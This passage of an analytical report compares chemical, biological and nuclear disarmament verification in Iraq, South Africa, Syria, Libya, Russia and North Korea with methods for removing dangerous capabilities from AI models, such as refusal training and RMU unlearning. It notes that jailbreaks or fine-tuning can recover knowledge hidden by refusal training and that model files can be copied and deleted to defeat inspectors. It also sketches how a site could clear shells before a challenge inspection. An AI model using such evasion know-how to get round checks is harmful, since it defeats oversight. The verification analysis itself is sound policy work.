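| Destroyed in the war | 41,998 | About 34,000 accepted; about 2,000 empty munitions uncertain; 550 filled shells missing |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 29,662 | About 13,660 accepted; 15,900 empty munitions not accounted for; about 100 biological munitions missing |
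| Total | 127,941 | |

Inspectors had therefore watched the destruction of fewer than a third of the munitions. "Accepted" means that wreckage, documents and other evidence made Iraq's account believable, often without an exact count. The published categories give no status for roughly 5,400 of the munitions lost in the war.

The method of destruction made a large difference to what UNSCOM could verify. Explosives leave fragments, from which UNSCOM could sometimes estimate how many weapons there had been, but melting leaves almost nothing to count. Iraq presented metal ingots as the remains of 15,000 rockets and 600 bombs, and UNSCOM judged them inadequate proof. Weighing the ingots could at most have shown that there was enough metal, and that metal could have come from something else.

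Even the munitions that inspectors handled didn't match the declaration exactly. Inspectors found 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had declared 6,880, and 12,792 mustard-filled artillery shells where it had declared 13,000. UNSCOM attributed discrepancies of several hundred to the difficulty of counting large piles. That explanation was reasonable, but the shortfall of 208 mustard shells was more than a third as large as the 550 missing shells that became one of UNSCOM's priority issues.

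UNSCOM had a reason to treat the 550 mustard shells differently. Iraq had declared them as a separate lot, "lost" shortly after the war, and argued that their contents would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site and found the agent still 94 to 97% pure after seven years, so any missing shells would probably have been usable.

### Why the remainder would not close

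When the amounts acquired and used are both large and nearly equal, a small error in either can exceed the unexplained remainder in a material balance.

Iraq declared that it had made or bought about 20,150 tonnes of its main chemical precursors and used 14,500 tonnes, which should have left 5,650. It declared that it had only 3,915 tonnes in January 1991, a gap of 1,735 tonnes. Iraq blamed the gap on incomplete records of deliveries and production, leaks, spills and poor storage.

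If Iraq's total for acquisitions were 5% too high and its total for use 5% too low, the errors would be about 1,008 and 725 tonnes. Together they would create a gap of about 1,733 tonnes even if Iraq had hidden nothing. It is easy to imagine either errors of that size in a wartime chemical industry or a secret store. Inspectors could not distinguish between the two by weighing the remaining material more carefully, because the uncertainty came from production and use years before they arrived.

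The same difficulty arose with bombs. In July 1998, an UNSCOM inspector found a document in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters recording how many bombs the force had used against Iran. Her Iraqi minders took it from her. Iraq eventually gave the document to the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM and began inspections in November 2002. Hans Blix, its head, told the Security Council in January 2003, in a speech printed by The Independent, that the document recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500.

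If Iraq had dropped fewer bombs, it should have had more left, and the opening figure of 127,941 munitions could be too low. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives the difference as 6,526 bombs. That is about 3% of all the special munitions Iraq declared, but Blix estimated that they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, compared with the 412.5 tonnes Iraq admitted to having in bulk storage in January 1991. Iraq said that the officer who compiled the document in 1995 had no figures for three airbases, whose records had been lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003, the month the inspectors withdrew.

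In February, according to UNMOVIC's text of another speech, Blix had warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes existed, though he did not rule it out. "Unaccounted for" meant that the records did not show what had happened to the material, but governments could easily take it to mean that a stockpile existed.

### VX and anthrax

Iraq at first admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. In 1996, after UNSCOM had found evidence of a larger effort, Iraq declared making 3.9 tonnes. It claimed to have dumped the last 1.5 tonnes on the ground in 1991 because the agent had spoiled. Soil samples from the site contained a VX breakdown product and a VX stabiliser. These findings supported the claim that Iraq had dumped VX there but did not confirm the quantity.

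In February 2003, Iraq proposed a way to measure how much VX it had dumped. UNMOVIC doubted that the result would be accurate enough, and said the main question was whether Iraq had learned to make VX that would keep. Even perfect proof that 1.5 tonnes of bad VX went into the soil would not have ruled out a better batch elsewhere. The stabiliser had spread so widely and deeply in the soil that Iraq must have used far more than the few grams it declared.

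Sampling also produced a dispute over the special warheads. In 1998, laboratory tests on warhead fragments found traces of VX breakdown products, although Iraq insisted that it had never put VX in missile warheads. In a second round of tests, one laboratory reported a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or possibly a detergent, and two others found no nerve-agent products. A positive sample can expose a false statement, but inspectors learn little from a negative one about weapons that are not at the site.

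UNMOVIC relied much more on inference for anthrax. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres in total and none in 1991. UNSCOM had estimated that Iraq could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on its equipment, or 15,000 to 25,000 litres based on missing bacterial growth medium. Iraq may have produced less than these estimates, because its factories may have been idle some of the time.

UNMOVIC then narrowed the range. It cited information that it called credible, from a source it did not publish, that Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent than it had declared. Iraq's fermenters could have made about that much anthrax in the first two weeks of 1991. That would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved its bulk agent to remote sites during the war, and was unlikely to have brought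 it back in July 1991 to destroy it at its main biological plant, where inspectors might arrive at any time. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

The quantities agree well, but the last step of the argument relies on what a sensible official would have done. The crews who destroyed Iraq's weapons were rushing to carry out a 48-hour order, so that was a weak basis for ruling out anything they might have done.

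### A true claim without proof

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, mostly in July, and found no credible sign that it made chemical munitions afterwards. Iraq had therefore been telling the truth on the main point since March 1992.

The group could not prove this either. It acknowledged that its account of the destruction depended heavily on Bilal, although other sources confirmed parts of it. It had fully examined fewer than one in 400 of more than 10,000 weapons caches, and estimated that its experts had reviewed at most about a tenth of Iraq's munitions. But it concentrated on the most likely sites and spoke to nearly 30 of the most important former chemical weapons scientists, none of whom admitted to working on chemical weapons after 1991 or knew of anyone suspected of it. Its judgement was probably right, because several kinds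 of evidence agreed and years of searching had turned up only scattered old munitions, including dozens recovered in 2004.

The fate of the 550 mustard shells remained unresolved. Most officials told the group that the shells had burned in an accident near Karbala, but a former head of Iraq's military industries claimed that Iraq had kept them. Even the people who carried out the destruction could lose track of what they had. According to Bilal, everyone forgot 10 tonnes of a mustard precursor for a month after the main destruction. Iraq burned it once someone remembered, and never declared it to the UN.

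Iraq's earlier concealment gave inspectors good reason to refuse to certify its claim. Until July 1995, Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme. The next month, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq handed over boxes of documents that had been stored at his chicken farm. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had reached by accepting Iraq's word. In 1997, inspectors identified another 325 pieces of production equipment and 275 tonnes of precursors that Iraq had kept from its chemical programme, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Iraq never corrected some of its false denials. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988, which it had claimed were used in a storage trial.

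This record did not justify confidence that weapons remained. Secret destruction without proper records would have left large gaps in the accounts whether or not Iraq had kept anything back, so the gaps were weak evidence either way. The suspicion came mostly from Iraq's lies, but Iraq had other things to hide, including documents and equipment that could help it restart its programmes, so inspectors could see that it was concealing something without knowing whether it was a weapon.

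By then Iraq could do little to repair the damage. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes proving a negative as, in many cases, "mission impossible" for an inspected country. The inspectors had asked for disclosures, but each late one made Iraq's next denial harder to believe. It was fair for the rules to put the burden of proof on Iraq, because Iraq controlled the information, but by 1992 much of the best evidence was in melted metal and contaminated soil.

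### How South Africa was cleared

South Africa also dismantled its weapons before any inspector saw them. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had secretly built and taken apart six nuclear devices (Pabian 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*). Two years later, the IAEA announced that it was satisfied that South Africa had accounted for all its nuclear material and ended the weapons programme (South African History Online, *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

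The work had begun before the announcement. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, describe it from the IAEA's side. South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement that September. Four days later, the IAEA's member states called for a check that its inventory was complete. From November, inspectors compared the declared inventory with operating and accounting records from the years of production, and analysed the type and quantity of the nuclear material. Von Baeckmann and colleagues stress that the inspectors needed the authorities' help to enter closed plants and read the old records.

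After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to the team and widened its task to the former weapons programme. South Africa invited the agency to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). In the 1970s the country had drilled two shafts in the Kalahari desert for underground nuclear tests, which it never carried out. It disabled the shafts in 1993 under IAEA supervision. Inspectors could still witness this small part of the destruction, which removed something that would have been useful for rebuilding the programme.

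The most difficult question was whether South Africa had made more weapons-grade uranium than it declared. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of waste that contains less of it. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in one of the two, apart from what stays in the plant:

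uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the waste

This balance has the same weakness as Iraq's. In a hypothetical plant with 300 tonnes of waste, misjudging the waste's average uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points would change the estimate of uranium-235 in the product by 30 kilograms. That is more than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the IAEA uses as its threshold for a quantity that could be enough for a bomb. In South Africa, the first balance for the pilot enrichment plant showed an apparent discrepancy. After further work on the operating records, the IAEA concluded that what the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared. That conclusion allowed for some error and could not rule out a small hidden quantity.

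UNMOVIC's lessons document explains the different outcomes by saying that South Africa admitted its past programme and invited inspections. This is only part of the explanation, because South Africa had let inspectors work for 16 months before it told them about the bombs, and by then it had destroyed weapon design documents. But it had kept the uranium and the records of its production. Inspectors could weigh and analyse the material from the devices, whereas Iraq had poured its VX into the soil. South Africa's programme was also much smaller, and none of its devices had been used in a war. A missing device would be easy to notice among six, while inspectors in Iraq could miscount a pile of munitions by several hundred.

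### Records and early witnesses

UNMOVIC's 2006 summary concludes that documents are critical because the physical evidence may no longer exist, and that destroying the documents can leave permanent doubts. But an owner's records are not enough by themselves. Iraq had a document for the warheads at Nibai, and an aerial photograph showed that the document was false. Records are far more convincing when they agree with something the owner doesn't control, such as a supplier's list of serial numbers.

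An owner that wants to be believed should therefore list each item before destroying it, let an outsider check the list, and leave remains that someone can count or sample. It should also keep the production records, even embarrassing ones. A developer that deletes the original version of an AI model and the logs of how it removed a dangerous skill may likewise be destroying the only proof that it told the truth.

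When inspectors arrive also matters. UNSCOM's first chemical weapons team reached Iraq in June 1991, before Bilal received his order. In early July, inspectors watched Iraq destroy the 48 missiles it had declared while it was preparing to blow up the ones it had hidden. UNSCOM did not have to excavate those 48, but its work on the other 85 lasted until November 1997.

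## Finding weapons that were never declared: Syria and the challenge inspection

In Iraq, inspectors spent years looking for weapons that mostly no longer existed. In Syria, inspectors were right to suspect that the government had kept something back, but finding the first hidden bombs took twelve years and a change of government.

### The declaration of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed more than 1,000 people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a plan with Russia under which Syria would join the CWC and give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined on 14 September, and the UN Security Council made the plan binding two weeks later.

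The declared part of the work went well, considering that it took place during a civil war. The government of Bashar al-Assad submitted its declaration in October, and by June 2014 ships had carried the declared chemicals out of Syria. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) gives the total as 1,308 tonnes. The OPCW later verified that these chemicals and the declared production plants had been destroyed.

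In 2014 the OPCW also set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's list was complete. The team compared Syria's statements with samples, documents and interviews, and recorded each serious gap as an "outstanding issue". In September 2020, for example, inspectors sampled large storage containers at a declared site and found an undiluted warfare agent that Syria's account did not explain. But the team needed the government's permission to enter Syria. In 2021 the government refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the formal rounds of consultation stopped for more than two years.

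By then there was much stronger evidence that the declaration was false. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and chlorine on 25 March. On 4 April, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN held the Syrian government responsible. Sarin's main precursor is a chemical called DF, and each way of making DF leaves its own impurities. The impurities in the Khan Shaykhun samples matched those in the DF that Syria had given up, so the investigators judged that the sarin had most likely come from the original stockpile, which Syria had supposedly handed over in full three years earlier.

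The attacks showed that Syria had kept sarin or its ingredients, or had made more, but they did not show where, and inspectors need a location even when they know a declaration is false. By May 2026 the OPCW had recorded 26 outstanding issues and resolved seven. It warned that the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. It also listed more than 100 undeclared suspect locations.

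### From suspicion to a find

Rebel forces overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, met the OPCW's Director-General in Damascus. OPCW teams began visiting suspect sites in March 2025, and by October the organisation again had a continuous presence in the country, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

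For a year, the visits produced leads but no weapons. Teams went to more than 20 locations and took 19 samples, and the OPCW judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of the places. War interrupted the search after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March.

They returned at the beginning of May with a list of high-priority sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. At several of these they found the bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Reuters there were more than 70 munitions, in an interview quoted in Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026). He also listed raw ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabilising additive. Hammoud (2026) reported in *Syria moves to destroy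 chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, written for Syria's state news agency SANA, that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

After that, Syria and the OPCW followed the ordinary procedure for declared weapons, and it moved quickly. In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July, the OPCW's Executive Council approved a plan for verifying destruction and arrangements for inspecting the storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs. In August, inspectors checked that the inventory matched the amended declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described these steps to the Security Council on 3 September, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations'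 *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

The 42 bombs belonged to the treaty's category 3, which Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. The August operation therefore destroyed delivery equipment but no chemical agent.

Denmark's representative told the September meeting that the Syrian military had found further precursors since June. In early November, an OPCW team identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). On 23 November, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile", according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report from the treaty members' annual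 conference in The Hague. It is unclear whether this operation was separate from the one in August. At the conference, which ended on 27 November, Syria and the other members were still discussing how to close Syria's chemical weapons file.

The members had restored Syria's rights in July, long before the search was complete. A 2021 decision had required Syria to declare everything and resolve every outstanding issue first, but in November 2025 the members let the Executive Council decide on the basis of "any progress made" instead. When the Council acted, 19 issues were still open. Member states cited "a significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). They had good reason to reward the new government's conduct, because a government that gets no credit for revealing weapons has less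 incentive to look for them.

Russia disputes that the finds show what Assad's government hid. Its representative told the Security Council in September that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, that the Islamic State had used chemical agents, and that the OPCW had produced no clear, verifiable evidence of who owned the weapons. The first two points are true, but they explain aerial bombs much less well than they would explain a few improvised mortar rounds, because a group without aircraft has little use for aerial bombs. The bombs were also of the type that OPCW investigators had linked to Syrian air force attacks.

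### What samples, documents, interviews and a new government each contributed

Samples were the most reliable evidence about places inspectors had already reached. When the OPCW returned in January 2026 to the buried barrels it had sampled the previous August, laboratories found a second warfare agent in them. But in one set of visits to eight undeclared sites, the teams took samples at only three. Chemical analysis also cannot detect an empty bomb that never held an agent.

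The OPCW says interviews with former weapons experts further supported its conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the entire programme. Witnesses can describe sites that no inspector has seen, but they can also forget or protect themselves. The new government's arrest of 18 suspects may make other former staff more careful about what they admit.

The authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more in March, which held over 7,500 pages. By June the total exceeded 60,000 pages, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The pages have to be scanned, translated and compared, so much of their value is probably still to come. Records of what the programme bought and produced could eventually support a material balance.

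The change of government mattered most. The assessment team used samples, documents and interviews for a decade under Assad and found discrepancies but no hidden depot. The same methods led to a depot in about 14 months under the new government. Syrian teams worked alongside the inspectors, and the government had facilitated 32 OPCW visits by June. Nakamitsu said the access and documents the government provided made the discovery possible. Sharaa's government also had little to lose by being honest, because the weapons incriminated its enemies.

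A change of government can also lead to the loss of evidence. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Katoub told Arms Control Today that the strikes had made the search harder. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported the location to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. The search is expensive even with a willing government. By March 2026, OPCW members had given or pledged €64 million to the organisation's fund for its Syrian missions.

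### Libya's shells and Russia's nerve agent

Libya's disarmament looked like a success for years. In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi renounced chemical and nuclear weapons, and in early 2004 Libya joined the CWC. It declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard and crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs while inspectors watched. American and British experts had also worked there with the government's cooperation.

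After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons he had not declared. In January 2012, inspectors confirmed more mustard and several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells. Gaddafi had handed over most of his arsenal but kept back the part that was ready to fire, and seven years of inspections had not revealed it. As in Syria, the disclosure came from people who had not made the original declaration.

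Russia's case involves a much smaller quantity. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. OPCW laboratories confirmed this and found the agent very pure. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself with the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle.

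The laboratories could identify the chemical but not who had made it. Britain's accusation relied mostly on police work, which traced two Russian military intelligence officers to Salisbury and found traces of the agent in their London hotel room. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement and denies ever having a programme called Novichok. It has pointed out, correctly, that other countries studied these chemicals. A defector had published their structures, and several laboratories had made small amounts. This weakens any argument based on the chemistry alone, but it does not explain the traces in the hotel room.

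In August 2020, another Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of agent, and Russia again denied responsibility.

If Britain is right, the 2017 certificate was accurate about what it covered, but Russia still had a chemical weapon. A few grams could have come from an old undeclared stock, or a laboratory could have made them later. Counting 40,000 tonnes of declared agent could not have ruled out either possibility. Russia had never declared Novichok agents, and the treaty's control lists did not include them until 2020.

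### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

The CWC's negotiators expected some members to hide weapons, so they included a right to search for them. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse.

In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections at any time and in any location. By 1991 it was asking for limits, because other states could use the same right to enter American defence plants. The final rules, in Part X of the Verification Annex, are a compromise between surprising the inspected state and protecting its secrets.

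The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It has to name the site, explain its concern and identify the treaty provisions it believes the other state has broken. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all the Council's members (31 of 41) vote to stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

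The clock then runs from the moment the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Hours from arrival | Latest time allowed for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry |
| +12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| +24 | The state proposes a different perimeter if it rejects the requested one |
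| +36 | The team reaches the perimeter and can watch the exits itself |
| +108 | The team gets access inside |
| +192 | The inspection ends, after up to 84 hours on site, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the boundary around the area that inspectors may search. If the state objects to the requested perimeter, it can propose another, but the alternative must contain the whole of the original area. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to negotiate at the site, and if they fail to agree, the state's perimeter becomes final. The state can't use this rule to exclude a suspicious building, but it can use it to delay the inspectors by up to three days.

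While they wait, the inspectors log and photograph traffic at the exits. They may take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also search departing vehicles other than private passenger cars, though the state may shield unrelated secrets inside them. They may not search people who are leaving.

Once inside, the team works under managed access, rules that let the state protect unrelated secrets while still addressing the inspectors' concern. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors test only for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to enter. If one of 20 similar buildings hides a laboratory and inspectors may enter any five, they have a 25% chance of picking the right one. A state that denies full access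 to something must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way, for instance by opening one corner of a covered machine.

Limiting the analysis to listed chemicals had a serious weakness in 2018, because no list included Novichoks. If inspectors had entered a Russian laboratory under that restriction, their instruments might have missed one.

### What a site could clear away

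A state that uses all the time it is allowed has five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. The first day is the most useful to a state that is cheating, because it gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and need not record departing vehicles until 12 hours after. For the next 24 hours the state keeps the record itself, and inspectors would have to trust its camera footage and logbooks unless they had satellite images to compare them with.

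Suppose a base holds 100 sarin-filled artillery shells, each weighing about 45 kilograms. Together they weigh 4.5 tonnes, so one truck could remove them on the first night. A second truck could take a small mixing unit and its drums. Documents and a few vials of agent could leave in a private car as late as the fifth day.

Removing the traces would be much harder. Sarin soaks into concrete, paint and rubber seals, and it runs into drains. Workers can destroy it quickly with bleach or caustic solution, but the reaction produces isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which lasts for years. Inspectors treat this compound as a marker for sarin because it has hardly any other source. In 1992, human rights investigators collected soil from bomb craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq that aircraft had attacked almost four years earlier, in August 1988. A British laboratory found breakdown products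 of sarin and mustard gas in the samples.

Thorough renovation doesn't always remove the evidence either. In 2003, Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for several months and made major alterations to the building. When the inspectors took samples, they still found particles of enriched uranium. Uranium lasts longer than a nerve agent and is easier to identify in tiny amounts, so this case somewhat overstates what a chemical inspector could find. But Iran had months to alter the building, compared with five days under the CWC.

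How much evidence remains depends on what the site was for. A production plant or filling station would probably leave detectable contamination. A bunker of well-sealed shells might leave none, and empty bombs like the 42 that Syria destroyed in August 2026 would leave no chemical trace. Five days would therefore be enough to hide much of what inspectors found in Syria, if the owner had trucks ready and somewhere unobserved to send them. Inspectors with a similar right to challenge AI developers would have even less time, because someone can copy a model file elsewhere and delete the original within minutes.

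### Why nobody has asked for one

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, even though states have accused one another of violations and had strong evidence of them in Syria. The Syrian and Russian cases help to test several possible explanations.

An accuser may fear a clean result. Imagine a government that is 80% sure that a certain base holds chemical weapons, and suppose that inspectors would have a 50% chance of detecting them after five days of clearing. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 67% sure:

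(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

A clean report would be weak evidence of innocence, but the accused state could present it as proof. It would also cover only one site. Syria had more than 100 suspect locations, so an accuser that picked the wrong one would have damaged its case about all the others. This explanation is persuasive, especially when an accuser knows that weapons exist but not where they are.

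The accuser would also have to reveal some of what it knows. A request that names one building can expose an informant or show how good a satellite's camera is. Intelligence agencies worry about this, and their errors over Iraq in 2003 made other governments less willing to take their word. But states sometimes share such material when the stakes are high enough, as the United States did in 1993 when it let the IAEA show American satellite photographs of North Korea to foreign diplomats.

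Fear of retaliation better explains why major powers have not requested challenge inspections of each other than why no one requested one in Syria. If the United States demanded entry to a Russian laboratory, Russia could demand entry to an American one. Congress prepared for such demands in 1998 by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security, although the treaty allows no such refusal. Assad's government had less to retaliate with, but Russia or Iran could have requested an inspection on its behalf.

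Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, where it vetoed the renewal of the joint OPCW–UN investigation in 2017. But its support would not have been enough to stop a challenge inspection, because no member of the OPCW's Executive Council has a veto and blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. When the Executive Council adopted its demands for a full Syrian declaration in July 2020, only Russia, China and Iran voted against them. Powerful allies are more useful after an inspection, when they can prevent the Security Council from punishing a violation. A state may reasonably ask why it should risk a challenge inspection if a successful one would have no consequences.

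States have held back from challenge inspections in large part because softer methods were available. In September 2013, the Executive Council gave the OPCW special powers in Syria, including the power to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted. This was close to a challenge inspection but required no formal accusation. From 2016 the Council also required inspections twice a year at two Syrian research centres. After the Navalny poisoning, 45 states used a milder provision of Article IX to send written questions to Russia, which had ten days to answer and replied with questions of its own.

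An accuser can easily pursue these routes for years, but they depend on the suspect's cooperation. Assad's government could delay a visit or withhold a visa, and the OPCW would record the delay as one more discrepancy. Inspectors also faced physical danger. In May 2014, an OPCW convoy came under fire on its way to investigate an attack, and a challenge team would have had to travel on the same roads.

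Supporters of the challenge right argue that it can work without ever being used. A government that wants to hide a weapons plant has to consider that any other member could send inspectors within days. It may decide against the plant, or build a smaller one in a worse place. Outsiders would not see a plant that was never built, so the absence of requests cannot prove that the right has failed.

The argument is plausible for large plants, which are hard to move and leave traces, but weaker for stored weapons. The right to request an inspection didn't stop Assad from keeping bombs or Gaddafi from keeping shells. Deterrence also requires a potential cheat to believe that someone will make a request, which is harder to believe after nobody made one over sarin attacks in Syria. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections and runs practice exercises, which keeps the procedure workable but doesn't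 show that a government would be willing to make the accusation.

### North Korea, 1993

The closest thing to a real test comes from the nuclear field. North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The next month, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took wipe samples from equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear centre and used radioactive decay to work out when plutonium had been separated there. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any found later has formed since the separation. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 14% within three years. A single operation should have left material of a single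 age. The samples indicated several operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted.

The chemistry showed that the declaration was wrong, but the inspectors needed to examine the waste to learn by how much. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to store nuclear waste and that North Korea had tried to disguise. North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formally requested a special inspection, the agency's procedure for visiting places outside the routine inspections. The agency's board of member states looked at the photographs and supported the request.

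On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. Under an October 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium production, and the United States agreed that the IAEA could wait years before settling the question of past production. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

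One can read this as evidence for or against intrusive inspections. The request did not get anyone into the waste sites, and it provoked a crisis in which the suspected country threatened to leave the treaty. A CWC member could do the same, since the CWC also allows withdrawal, on 90 days' notice. But other governments learned a good deal from the refusal, because a country with an innocent explanation for two waste stores had little reason to abandon a treaty over them. The crisis also led to a freeze that inspectors monitored for eight years.

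The IAEA's procedure also differs from the CWC's in who can start it. Blix could act on his own inspectors' findings, although he needed the board's support to press the demand. Under the CWC, only a member state can request a challenge inspection, and it has to accuse another government by name. The OPCW staff who had catalogued the gaps in Syria's declaration could not request one while Assad was in power.

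## Ways to remove a capability from an AI model, and what each leaves behind

In Iraq, inspectors could learn much more about weapons that crews had blown up than about weapons that crews had melted. The method of removal matters for an AI model too, because it largely determines how much of the capability stays in the weights. Refusal training leaves almost all of it, and deleting the model leaves none. The methods in between are harder to rank because researchers have tested them on different models and skills, and because a strong method applied carelessly can leave more of the capability than a weaker one applied well.

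### Training the model to refuse

Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests takes less computing power than any other method, and only a tiny share of what the original training used. Developers fine-tune the model on pairs of requests and refusals, or collect people's preferences between possible answers and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This does little harm to the model's other skills, although it may start refusing harmless questions that look like dangerous ones.

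It also leaves the capability almost untouched. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that common forms of safety training hide dangerous knowledge by making minimal changes to the weights. Users can often reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusals, and fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can expose it by accident. Proud and Fram's refusing models fit this pattern, since they could still pick out most of the right answers.

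### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make each next word of a text more likely. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses this for dangerous texts, making each next word less likely. This can damage the model's general use of language, so many methods also train the model to keep its performance on harmless texts.

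Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced, works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer converts every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations at one layer when it reads dangerous text, so that the later layers have little to work with. Training minimises a loss, or measure of error, with two terms:

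L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over tokens t in dangerous text of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t in harmless text of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_old(t) and M_new(t) are the activations for token t at the chosen layer of the original and edited models. The double bars and the square stand for the squared distance between two lists of numbers. In the forget term, u is a list of random numbers that the researchers draw once, scale to length 1 and keep fixed. They multiply it by c to make the target large, because later layers have trouble processing unusually large activations. The forget term shrinks as the activations for every dangerous token move towards the same meaningless point. The retain term grows if the activations for harmless text drift from what they were, and α sets how much that drift counts.

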